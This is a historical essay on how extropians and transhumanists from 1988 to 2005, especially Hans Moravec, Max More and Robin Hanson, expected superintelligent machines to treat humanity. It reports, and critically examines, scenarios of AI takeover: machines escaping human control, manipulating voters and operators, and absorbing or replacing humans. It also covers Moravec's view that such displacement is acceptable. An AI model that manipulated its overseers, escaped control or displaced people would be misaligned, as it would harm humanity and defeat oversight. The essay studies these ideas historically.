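# Expectations of a Benevolent Superintelligence among Extropians and Transhumanists, 1988–2005

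## Who the extropians were and what they expected of superintelligence

Extropianism is a branch of transhumanism, the view that humans may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. The philosopher Max More led the movement. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defines "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and capacity for growth. Extropians wanted to increase it. Between 1988 and about 2005, they and their transhumanist friends had one of the first sustained debates about how machines smarter than humans would treat humanity. Many of them expected the machines to be good, or at least to leave people better off. Others doubted it, and around 2000 part of the circle concluded that a machine would have whatever goals its design gave it.

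### The circle and its two lists

Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote under the name Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. According to *The Subculture*, an undated book chapter on the movement, they founded the Extropy Institute with the futurist FM-2030 two years later, while the community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, a co-founder, apparently More himself judging by the details, recalled being one of two graduate students with no money. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met the group in a crowded apartment in Culver City, California, and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. Their interests ranged widely, and one issue of the magazine included the roboticist Hans Moravec's "Pigs in cyberspace" along with articles by the programmer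 Hal Finney on electronic cash and J. Storrs Hall on computers with molecular parts.

The extropians did much of their arguing by email. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, recalled that Perry Metzger started the Extropians mailing list and very soon turned it over to others. Finney (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, reported joining in August 1991 and estimated that the list was about five years old. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names among the prominent members the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Such rosters need some caution because they don't distinguish people who posted daily from those who merely associated with them.

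In April 1999 Yudkowsky, still in his teens, started a new mailing list. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list its parent and relayed three complaints about the older list: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He wanted people who would help bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He barred general discussion of ethics and of whether a future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians list.

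SL4 followed within a year. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000 and the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, to July. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured which technologies a person could contemplate calmly, regardless of how much that person knew about them. Someone at level two could contemplate galactic exploration calmly. Level four was for the most extreme ideas in circulation.

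The moral questions came up again on SL4. *My recollection of how this all got started*, a member's memoir, describes an important dispute there over whether artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) would be safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky arguing for dangerous. The member also remembers Finney, Drexler, Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel from those years, but is not sure who was on the list. People could take part in both lists. In April 2001 a subscriber, Arctic Fox (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, referred Extropians to the SL4 archive for its debates on self-improving AI. The Extropy Institute lent the server for SL4's first live chat in February 2002, which Yudkowsky (2002) announced in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*.

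### What they read and the words they used

Newcomers to the Extropians mailing list received a reading list before they joined the debates. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, McFadzean (1996) reposted the welcome message he sent out as the mailing list's manager. It included Finney's warning that the answer to most questions would be to read the book first. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was on the reading list and among the ten books that More recommended before all others.

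Drexler wrote about molecular nanotechnology, in which molecule-sized machines he called assemblers would build objects by setting reactive molecules in place one after another. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, which would make manufacturing very cheap. Drexler expected the same tools to repair the body cell by cell. He also expected machine intelligence, in particular automated engineers that would design far faster than people. In the later chapters of the same book, he warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines both threatened life on Earth. The extropians took from him their picture of what a superior mind could do once it could act on the physical world.

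Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. The usual proposal is to scan the brain finely enough to record how its cells connect and behave, and then run a working model of it on a machine. Max More listed uploading among the long-term ways to conquer death. Uploading matters to the argument about benevolence because it means some of the superior minds of the future might be former humans.

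A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. List members often wrote "SI", or "Power", after the godlike minds in a novel by Vernor Vinge. Vinge, a mathematician as well as a novelist, also gave the name "Singularity" to the moment when minds smarter than humans appear and prediction from past experience fails. Plenty of people used his word more loosely. More's *Principles* describe a time of change so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it, and do not tie it to smarter minds at all; Molloy (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, posted a text in which human culture enters "runaway complexity" in 10 to 140 years. Robert Munafo's *Extropianism*, a web page that he began in the 1990s and still maintains, preserves the most literal version. World population, he argued, had followed a hyperbola:

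population = C / (K − year)

with C at about 2 × 10¹¹ and K at about 2027. As the year approaches K, the denominator goes to zero and the population to infinity. That cannot happen, so something has to break before then. Munafo thought that the curve fitted quite well in 1998. With his rounded constants it gives 6.9 billion people for that year, which is nearly a billion too many, and a head count is in any case no evidence about the character of a machine.

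Munafo also reports that extropians generally believed superintelligence would bring solutions to all the world's problems. This is one man's recollection of a movement from which he later kept his distance, but the belief is easy to recognise. It assumes that a superintelligence able to solve these problems would do so, when a machine that could cure every disease might not be motivated to.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a more intelligent one. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

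*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) collects passages from Good's other papers that show he meant the proviso seriously. In 1959 Good thought that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was arguing that an off switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation.

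### Five claims that ran together

If Good was right, somebody has to make the machine docile. Extropians who expected things to go well generally had a reason to think this was unnecessary, or that it would not matter much if nobody did it. Their reasons amount to five separate claims, and writers often shifted between them.

The moral-insight argument holds that a smart enough mind will discover what is right and therefore do it. The argument requires both that there are moral truths intelligence can discover and that discovering them would move the machine to act. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Good came close to the idea in 1982. Muehlhauser quotes him suggesting that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of an ethical machine. But Good wanted answers that a designer could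 use, and in the quoted passage he doesn't assume that the machine would act on them itself.

Even if both halves are true, it does not follow that humans do well. Suppose the right act is whichever one produces the most total happiness, counting every mind equally. A superintelligence works this out, and also works out that the matter in the Earth's cities and farms would make computers for a trillion happy minds. By that standard, it acts rightly when it takes the planet apart and kills several billion people. Acting rightly therefore differs from benevolence, in the sense of acting for the good of humans. True morality may forbid the killing, but that is a further claim about what morality contains, and the machine's intelligence does not establish it.

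A second line of thought, which draws mostly on Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), is that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and would inherit human values. Some inheritance is plausible, because people would build and teach the machines, which would start from human science and language. It is less clear that the machines would also inherit any affection for humans, since a civilisation can keep its ancestors' mathematics without caring about its ancestors. Whether they would be benevolent therefore depends on which values they inherit and by what mechanism, since they would not inherit human genes.

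Other extropians expected humans to merge with their technology and become the superintelligence themselves. More wrote this into the *Principles*, which said that people would evolve together with the products of their minds and finally join them in a "posthuman synthesis". Anyone who merged would not need a machine's goodwill. However, if a separate superintelligence arrived before the merger, ordinary humans would still need its goodwill. People who declined to merge would also depend on the kindness of those who did.

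The claim about trade and law doesn't depend on the machine being kind. A selfish machine might still buy from humans instead of robbing them if robbery were less profitable, or if the laws that protected human property also protected machines from one another. More's *Principles* commend game theory and decision theory for revealing the benefits of cooperation, and rely throughout on markets and voluntary order. But More was writing about how people should deal with one another. Extending the point to a being vastly stronger than its trading partners requires another argument, since cooperation is most beneficial when the other side has something to offer or can retaliate.

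Finally, some writers held that it would be acceptable for machines to replace humanity. This is a judgement about value rather than a prediction of benevolence, and a person can hold it while expecting the machines to be indifferent to human beings. In 1970, for example, Good considered what would follow if humans died out and left a society of machines that were not conscious. He thought such a world would be pointless, with a utility of zero, but preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, whose utility he took to be negative. His preference did not depend on the machines being kind. Extropians who wrote as calmly about humanity's successors could easily be misread as confident that those successors would behave well. Counting every cheerful remark about posthuman minds as an expectation of benevolence would therefore greatly overstate how common that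 expectation was.

### The surviving record

The kind of evidence available for who believed what changes in July 1996, when the Extropians list moved to a new server with a public archive on the web. The list was private at first, and subscribers agreed not to store or publish one another's messages without permission, according to *Re: PR disasters* (2000), whose writer thought the rule was meant to let people speak without fear that their words would be used against them later. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, mentioned employers in particular, and More confirmed that this had been one consideration.

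The list's privacy seems to have ended in 1996, not 1998 as Muehlhauser wrote. More's messages from the time date the change to that summer, and by October the welcome message told subscribers that their posts would appear in public. Wei Dai, a programmer and longtime subscriber who had put a copy of the archive online, commented beneath Muehlhauser's article that the archive included posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong.

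Posts from before mid-1996 may still survive in private copies. More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber that no archive of the list existed, presumably meaning a public one. When Yudkowsky protested three years later at the destruction of five years of posts, More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied that he had practically all of them and believed that a couple of other people did too. Nobody can publish that material without asking everyone who wrote it. Evidence of what extropians thought before mid-1996 therefore comes mainly from books, essays and the magazine, which are finished statements by a few prominent people, while later evidence includes a great deal of casual email. If opinion appears to become more quarrelsome around then, the change in sources may be the reason. There is also a smaller, later gap, because the old list ran into technical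 trouble and restarted on a new platform. Commenters on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* put about a year and a half between the end of Wei Dai's copy and the start of the new archive.

The email record is biased toward people who liked writing email. The rules on the Extropians list also discouraged some kinds of opponent. McFadzean told newcomers that the list was no place for debating the basics, and that arguments in favour of a natural death at sixty would probably be refuted and then ignored. Yudkowsky described SL4, which had moderators, as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. Members still disagreed constantly about machines, but people who found the whole project repellent had little reason to subscribe, and subscribers who read without posting left no record of what they expected.

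## 1988–1999: Hans Moravec's robots as humanity's descendants

Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, left one of the fullest accounts from this period of what intelligent machines would do with people. He posted to the Extropians list, and More included *The Age of Robots* (1994) in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference. The Extropians took their picture of machines as humanity's offspring from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He spent the next ten years working out what would happen to humans, and his conclusions were much less comforting than the book's title suggests.

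### Culture leaves its carriers behind

Moravec (1989) begins his argument in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, with the information in DNA. About a billion bits specify a human being, and evolution needed some three billion years of blind trial to find them. Animals that can learn adapt faster, because changing the connections between nerve cells doesn't require a new body for each experiment. When animals began to pass on what they had learned, by example and later by language, they gained a second form of inheritance alongside their genes. He argues that technical culture now rediscovers in years what biological evolution took millions of years to find.

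Moravec expected culture to stop depending on people to carry it. In passages from *Mind Children* collected on the website organism.earth, he describes machines that can maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, leaving human DNA "out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover. The essay *Memetic Takeover* traces the phrase to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who held that life on Earth had already been through several such takeovers. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first genetic material was clay, later replaced by DNA, a precedent that offers little reassurance about how machines would treat humans.

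Moravec expected biological life to lose to machines because it is slow and fragile. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, compared with billions for computer components, and protein survives only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. He thought genetic engineering could not close the gap, and that a superhuman made of protein would be a "second-rate kind of robot".

In *Mind Children*, Moravec foresees a world in which the human race has been swept away by cultural change, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". By calling the machines "progeny", he encourages readers to see them as children. His evolutionary argument supports the prediction that machines will displace humans, but it doesn't support this family feeling, because competition among machines would preserve an affection for humans only if it helped them compete.

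Moravec disliked the idea of being a spectator while machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. He proposed that people join the machines by uploading their minds, and *After Life* describes the operation. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between tissue and program, and notices no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. The patient might not remain the same person for long, because Moravec expected uploaded minds to exchange memories and skills so freely that each would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences.

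### How soon, and with what motives

Moravec dated all this from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and each reports roughly ten results a second. Computer vision programs of the 1980s needed at least 100 instructions to produce one comparable result. So the retina does the work of

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

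The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec used 10,000, the geometric mean, as a compromise and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. That was 10,000 times as fast as the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day, and a million times as fast as a desktop computer. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so a personal computer should match a brain in about forty years.

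In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec set out a timetable for four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that would run programs for physical jobs as personal computers run programs for office work.

| Years | Millions of instructions per second | Comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | reptile | finding its way and handling objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | mammal | learning from success and failure |
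| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | primate | simulating the world before acting |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | human | reasoning |

The last row doesn't agree with Moravec's arithmetic. Ten trillion instructions per second is 10 million in the table's units, so the fourth generation would have had less than a third of the brain's computing power. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), a shorter version of the essay, raised the figure to 30 million, and *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* later put the brain at almost 100 million. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, a tenfold mistake delays the forecast by less than seven years. He took a bigger risk in expecting robotics to supply the software by retracing the evolution of animal minds, one ability at a time.

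Moravec's robots first have motives in the second generation, which he gave separate programs called conditioning modules. These reward some outcomes and punish others, and so determine what the robot likes. *After Life* had already suggested how to make a robot kind. If the robot carries a model of the people around it, a module can send a "trouble" signal whenever the model shows somebody in distress, and the robot will learn to avoid causing distress. The robot behaves kindly because a programmer installed that module, and a robot with the same intelligence but a different module would behave differently.

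### Retirement at the robots' expense

Moravec argued that by the middle of the twenty-first century robots would do nearly all useful work, leaving people without wages to buy what the robots made. Shareholders would still be rich. Everyone else would vote to tax the robot companies and distribute the money through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He called the outcome the long, comfortable retirement of the original human race.

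The pension lasts only as long as the companies pay, so most of the scheme is about keeping them obedient. Robots would not vote, and Moravec had few qualms about holding superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because a robot, unlike a human slave, can be built to enjoy the role, as the worker castes of social insects evolved to. Voters could fine or dissolve a company that misbehaved, or intervene in its software beforehand.

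Moravec expected a robot company to have immensely powerful modules for reasoning and simulation, and much simpler modules that decided which outcomes were desirable. He proposed writing the law into the simpler modules. His model was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which bind the robots in Asimov's stories to protect and obey humans, but he wanted something far longer, perhaps the entire body of corporate law with human rights and antitrust provisions, each with a weight to settle conflicts. A company built this way would have "no desire to cheat", but it might still find creative readings of the rules, so he allowed for a period of tuning. Under police clauses, law-abiding companies would join to cut off the occasional rogue or use force against it, and antitrust clauses would break up any company that grew too large.

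Here people choose the goals, which sit in a separate module from the intelligence, and Moravec makes no appeal to the wisdom of advanced minds. He published this idea years before part of the extropian circle reached a similar view around 2000, but he worried much less than they would about getting the goals right. His tuning period works only if people notice when a machine far cleverer than they are misreads the law, and can still correct it.

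The voters are a weak point too. Companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology, and in the 1993 essay Moravec expects the superintelligences to manage people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Yet these same people, as voters, decide the tax code. If the companies can steer them, the electorate controls the companies only formally. The shorter 1994 version omits the passage but doesn't fix the problem.

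In *Superhumanism*, his 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired*, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt suggested that robot companies would exploit loopholes, since companies already evade regulations. Moravec pointed to the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules for robots that broke the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people made the machines and the laws, and called that work the most important thing humanity would ever do.

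### Life among the Exes

Moravec expected that some people would not be content with a pension. He feared that a human who became an expandable robot, with no corporate law built in, could trample the planet, perhaps by accident. Under his proposed compromise, people could improve their biology within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human being, along with police protection, income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space, and complete freedom there.

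Companies would also send machines into space, where energy would be cheap and they could avoid Earth's high taxes on dangerous facilities. Occasionally a parent company would fail, leaving a research division running on an asteroid with nobody in charge. Moravec described the result to Platt as "superintelligent wildlife". He called both kinds of exile, the former humans and the former companies, Exes.

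Former humans would never have had any built-in law. Former companies would have it, but they would seldom meet the situations it was written for, and it would matter less as they redesigned themselves without instructions from voters. The Exes would compete, and a slow one would be "likely to be eaten", with its matter, energy and useful thoughts serving somebody else's purposes. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before leaving.

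Even so, he expected the Exes to be decent, partly because a mind that keeps rebuilding itself cannot foresee the consequences of changing its most basic principles, and so will be cautious about changing them. Moravec imagined each Ex with a detailed design that it revised constantly and a constitution that it hardly ever changed. He thought former companies would keep much of corporate law and former humans would stay decent, since he saw no reason anyone would choose to become a psychopath.

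This is a fair argument for conservatism. But it protects rules that have worked in the conditions where the mind now lives, and the rules about serving human customers proved themselves on Earth. Moravec also let the constitutions evolve, so that those that worked better would spread and the worst would die out. A clause requiring an Ex to leave a useful planet to its slow inhabitants would have to survive this process even though it deprived the Ex of a planet. An Ex could also become psychopathic without choosing to, by dropping one small scruple at each redesign. In *Re: Moravec article available*, Hanson (2000) quoted with approval a passage in which Moravec wrote that long-run survival requires change "in directions not of your own choosing". That seems right, and it makes a constitution an unreliable way to preserve a promise to humanity.

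His other reason was reputation. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, while an Ex would remember its dealings with billions. Cheats would find no partners. Honest Exes would have their pick of exchanges and joint ventures, and among beings that lived indefinitely a good name would go on paying indefinitely. Moravec left it at that, but the theory of repeated games lets one put the point exactly. Suppose cheating brings a single gain G and costs the cheat a benefit B in every later round, where p is the chance that dealings continue from one round to the next. Honesty pays when

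G < B × p / (1 − p).

The right-hand side equals B if p is 0.5 and 99 times B if p is 0.99, so long life does make honesty more profitable, as Moravec said.

But everything on the right is multiplied by B, the value of staying on good terms. A planet-sized mind may gain almost nothing from staying on good terms with an ordinary human, and then immortality doesn't help, because 99 times almost nothing is still very little. The best reply is that other Exes are watching. An Ex that robs the weak shows them how it might treat them if they became weak, as any Ex might some day. This could protect humans in a society that punished such behaviour, but in Moravec's space the strong routinely absorb the slow, so one more absorption would shock nobody. The luckiest latecomers in his story negotiate "favorable absorption terms" beforehand, and he compares them to graduates meeting recruiters, or to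 Faust. Whether humans would have enough to sell to make trade worthwhile became a separate argument later in the decade.

Moravec also told Platt that the Exes would rarely fight one another, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can eat the pieces. This deterrence depends on the two sides being nearly equal, so it would not protect humans, who could not inflict serious losses on an Ex.

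### Hanson's objection

The sharpest contemporary criticism came from the Extropians list, where Moravec had posted the chapter. Daily digests of the list from late July 1993 survive outside the public archive, so the exchange is a rare sample of how members talked before 1996. The Extropians Digest (1993) of 26 July includes a review by Robin Hanson, who had not yet trained as an economist and said he wanted to partly because of sloppy economics among futurists.

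Hanson doubted several steps in Moravec's argument. People in 1993 were rich beyond the imagination of the ancients and still aggressive, so he saw little reason to expect robot wealth to end aggression. He also questioned whether stupidity caused war, and so whether cleverer beings would fight less. He objected mainly that Moravec had described a peaceful, socialist Earth and a "dog-eat-dog scramble" in space, when the two places were hardly different enough to have such different politics. He argued that if people on Earth had the desire and power to impose built-in laws on robots, they would do so across the solar system, and that if competition in space destroyed everyone who accepted such laws, it would do the same on Earth. Hanson suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had settled the matter by giving each its own location.

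Moravec replied in the next day's Extropians Digest (1993). He said he had meant only that intelligence sometimes prevents war, and pointed to the nuclear standoff. He quickly conceded the main complaint, writing that the "easiest future" was one in which robots seized control at the first opportunity and left biology "a dead duck". His own scheme "holds the fort a little longer", in one unusual place, through some deft engineering of robots and society. He thought Earth could organise its own defence for a while but could make little headway against the wild life outside.

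Hanson was right that the two halves could not last side by side, but Moravec had never expected them to. He then posted the opening of his next chapter to show how their coexistence would end. In it, the Exes turn ever more matter into computing machinery, and the zone of conversion, with Earth at its centre, spreads outward at nearly the speed of light. Earth's robot defenders are "helpless against a wave that subverts their very substance", and they and the people they guard may continue only as simulations.

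Moravec regarded this as a kind of safety, and he calculated that it would take little storage. A theoretical limit, the Bekenstein bound, allows about 10⁴⁵ bits in the matter of a single human body. He estimated that everyone then alive, each with surroundings, would fit into 10²⁸ bits. A mind with such resources could therefore keep all of humanity in a tiny fraction of its storage, but that wouldn't give it a reason to treat them well. Moravec expected the minds to rerun past ages repeatedly, sometimes faithfully and sometimes as fiction. In a faithful rerun of human history, people would suffer the plagues and massacres again. He does not discuss whether a benevolent mind would do this.

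Other list members were uneasy that week. Steve Witham, who signed himself FutureNerd, doubted that anyone could keep AIs enslaved for long. He thought the hardware would probably be plentiful by the time the software was ready, so once a copy of an AI leaked onto a public file server, "it's all over". Paul Whitmore complained of a "near-luddite strain of anxiety" in the posts about competing with robots.

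### Children or replacements

Minsky (1994) took up Moravec's family metaphor in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for *Scientific American*. He borrowed the term "mind-children" and answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He said that it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them" because people would replace their own worn-out parts, and in the end their brains, and so turn themselves into machines.

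Minsky saw that somebody would have to design the characters of these mind-children. The metaphor makes this easy to overlook, because parents don't design their children's characters. He asked how many mind-children to produce, what they should know and who should decide their attributes, and he observed that no popular ethical system was adequate for such questions. He did not answer them, nor did he consider how the new minds would treat people who remained biological. There might be many such people, since when he tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think that human lives were long enough already.

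In the *Wired* interview Moravec gave his fullest defence of the metaphor. He said robots would learn everything they knew from people, and their goals would imitate human ones. A third-generation robot would have only its owner's best interests at heart, "because that's how it's programmed", and the fourth generation would add intelligence to the same personality. Platt pointed out that the machines would later break free of human control and bring about humanity's demise. Moravec said he didn't consider it a demise. The robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

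The comparison fails because the descendants in Moravec's story cause humanity's end by using the planet for their own purposes. Parents die of old age, usually cared for and mourned by their children, and would die even if they had none. Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long once the machines in space had outgrown their cousins on Earth, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". Afterwards the machines would be interested in humans for the same reason that people are interested in the origins of life, and might reconstruct them. Such curiosity is compatible with any kind of treatment, as biologists' interest in bacteria shows.

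Platt quoted several of Moravec's critics. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific", and the reviewer Poovan Murugesan spoke of "irresponsible optimism". At least as Platt reports them, these responses express disgust more than they argue. An undated online text, *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, makes a better argument that the machines will not think or feel like humans, if only because they will have different problems to solve to survive. It adds that they might exterminate humanity and then quickly die out, leaving no heirs. Moravec could hardly dispute that the machines would face different problems, since he had written that the frontier would shape its residents under conditions very unlike those on Earth.

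Moravec had told the list to expect his second book on the subject early in 1994, but he was still looking for a publisher when Platt met him, and the book came out as *Robot* at the end of 1998. In a preview, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, Moravec (1998) compared the village of Latooka with Manhattan to show that culture had changed much too fast for human biology to keep up. A bookseller's description on AbeBooks quotes his account of intelligent machines that will grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values", and can therefore count as children of our minds. This is his plainest statement that values would pass to the machines along with knowledge. He had a mechanism that might achieve this for robots under human law, but his constitutions for the Exes were free to evolve into something else.

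Moravec therefore did not simply expect superintelligence to be good. He thought that it would be good to people where people had built it to be, on one planet and for a limited time, and he described superintelligence that was free to grow as "too dangerous for Earth". Among the Exes he predicted fair dealing between equals, but he said that slow humans would often be eaten. He also proposed judging the outcome differently. If the machines are humanity's children, their success is a human success and the loss of the original species is bearable. That judgement may be defensible, and it has found new defenders since, but no fact about how the machines would behave could establish it. Bill Joy took Moravec's forecasts seriously, but in 2000 he used them to argue for giving up the research.

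## 1988–1998: Extropian optimism and what it assumed about machines

Moravec described what he expected the machines to do, but Max More's Extropian Principles, the nearest thing the movement had to a creed, barely discuss it. More wrote about how people should live and what kind of society they should want. He mentioned artificial intelligence mostly in lists of promising technologies, alongside virtual reality and off-planet migration. Extropians had to work out what the principles implied about machines with goals of their own, and they reached quite different answers.

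### Five principles, then seven

More published the first version of the principles in *Extropy* in the summer of 1990 and was still revising them in 2003. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Principles Of Extropy* preserves BEST DO IT SO, the mnemonic for the five principles in version 2.5, from 1993. Boundless expansion meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, and spreading into the universe. Self-transformation meant moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement through reason and experiment. Dynamic optimism meant acting on positive expectations, and intelligent technology meant using science to overcome natural limits. Spontaneous order meant voluntary coordination without a central plan.

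The wording of the Extropian Principles changed often. In August 1992, according to a copy on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, extropians sought "personal power". By the following year, More had softened this to "effectiveness". In August 1996 he decided to replace spontaneous order with "self-ownership" and thought he might need only four principles, but he did neither. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the list that September to criticise his new draft. He had seven principles and wanted a more sober style.

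| Version 2.6 (January 1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society |
| | Self-Direction |
| | Rational Thinking |

More's stated politics became milder. In 1996 he described society as evolving away from democracy, among other things, and towards a network of autonomous agents coordinated by the market. In 1998 he accepted many kinds of social order, as long as people were free to leave, and endorsed the rule of law.

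A few smaller edits concern machines. In 1996 More wrote of people "merging with" their technology, and in 1998 he wrote of integrating it "into ourselves", which makes it clearer that people are supposed to survive the process. He also dropped a sentence saying that some extropians expected a Singularity, and added that technologies should suit people instead of forcing people to adapt. But he made one prediction more confidently. In the 1996 version, the coming decades would bring changes "that we can use to" expand our opportunities, and in the 1998 version they would bring changes "that will" expand them.

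Subscribers may not all have held these views. Hanson told More in July 1996 that he wanted to find out what members had in common, and acknowledged that most of them, including himself, might not be attracted to one of the principles.

### Optimism as a habit and as a forecast

More devoted an essay to dynamic optimism in the eighth issue of *Extropy* and set out the idea again in the Principles. Dynamic optimism is a habit of attention and action. The optimist looks for opportunities, treats difficulties as challenges and learns from mistakes without dwelling on them. He admits that problems exist but doesn't let them dominate his thinking. None of this requires a prediction, since a climber may do better by looking for the next handhold than by thinking about the drop, even if she is unlikely to reach the top.

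More contrasted this attitude with faith, which he defined as confidence that an external force, such as God, the State or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. Faith makes people passive, he wrote, by promising progress as "a gift bestowed on us by superior forces". A superintelligence that cured every disease would be such a gift, so people who simply waited for one were not dynamic optimists by More's definition. An extropian could answer that the machine would not be an external force, because people would build it or become it. That answer is reasonable from somebody who is working on how to make the machine benevolent, but much weaker from somebody who expects intelligence alone to make it benevolent.

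However, More did not separate the habit from the forecast. In the same section he pointed to rising living standards, faster scientific learning and evolving moral practices, and wrote that "we project continuing progress". When Eric Watt Forste, another list member, complained in August 1996 that people kept inventing a principle of "boundless optimism", More agreed that the tendency was annoying, although his own text had encouraged it.

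Forecasts about machines were common on the list. Rich Walker, who worked in robotics, wrote in the Extropians Digest of 17 July 1993 that machines might replace about 90% of the workforce in most countries. He worried about the first fifteen years, when the owners would keep the profits and most people would have no money. He thought the long term would "clearly be rather pleasant", but did not say why.

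Paul Whitmore, who had complained about the list's anxiety over robots, argued that nothing in the past century suggested the interesting problems were running out, and that there would always be more possible goods than means to produce them. If choosing among goods became the bottleneck, he said, humans could specialise in choosing and be well paid for it. He thought Americans already had this relationship with Japan, as sophisticated consumers of what the Japanese made. Dave Krieger replied in the Extropians Digest that this relationship couldn't last, because Americans would eventually spend "an entire continent of capital" on Walkmans and video recorders.

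Whitmore's history is evidence about jobs. He assumed that the robots, or their owners, would go on paying humans for their taste, but there was no evidence for this in the past century, because no machine had yet decided whom to pay. Neither he nor Walker cited More's principle, so their optimism may have come from elsewhere.

### Order without a designer

A spontaneous order is a pattern that emerges from the actions of many agents, though none planned it. Market prices are the usual example. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less, though most never hear about the mine. In *Order Without Orderers*, published in *Extropy*, More (1991) reminded transhumanists that the technologies they wanted would cause enormous social changes, and argued that respect for spontaneous ordering should constrain how they pursued their goals.

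More came to see self-organisation nearly everywhere. In September 1996 he listed as examples evolution, the brain and "agoric" computing, in which programs bid against one another for a computer's resources. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported his view that research on self-organising systems supported his free-market economics. If brains, markets and software all organise themselves without a supervisor, one might expect a society that includes artificial minds to do so too.

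In the Extropians Digest of 26 July 1993, Dean Tribble relayed a friend's radical suggestion that the market was the right moral system for all agents, and that even birds and bees should be adapted to evolve within it once the technology existed. This would end predation, which the system would not allow. Tribble remarked that it would be hard to implement. It would also not happen spontaneously, since somebody would have to redesign the animals and enforce the ban.

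Tribble was more careful. He thought that the rules people call natural law last only while incentives reward them. He also thought that above some level of violence, a totalitarian regime might be more effective than a free one, and that backup copies of people, or group minds, might dramatically change which rules were stable among intelligent agents. These points make spontaneous order much less reassuring, because it has worked among humans who are roughly equal in strength and can be killed, and machines might meet neither condition.

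More ran into a related difficulty when he discussed governments in August 1996. He allowed that spontaneously ordering processes can produce results "inimical to spontaneous order", then suggested restricting the term to exclude the brutality and false beliefs behind powerful governments. Peter McCluskey, a programmer, told More he was puzzled why false beliefs or random circumstances should be inconsistent with spontaneous order.

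Under the broad definition of spontaneous order, unplanned competition among machines could end with one machine stopping all further competition. The narrow definition rules out domination only by excluding any process that leads to it, so nobody could tell in advance whether a world with superintelligence would qualify.

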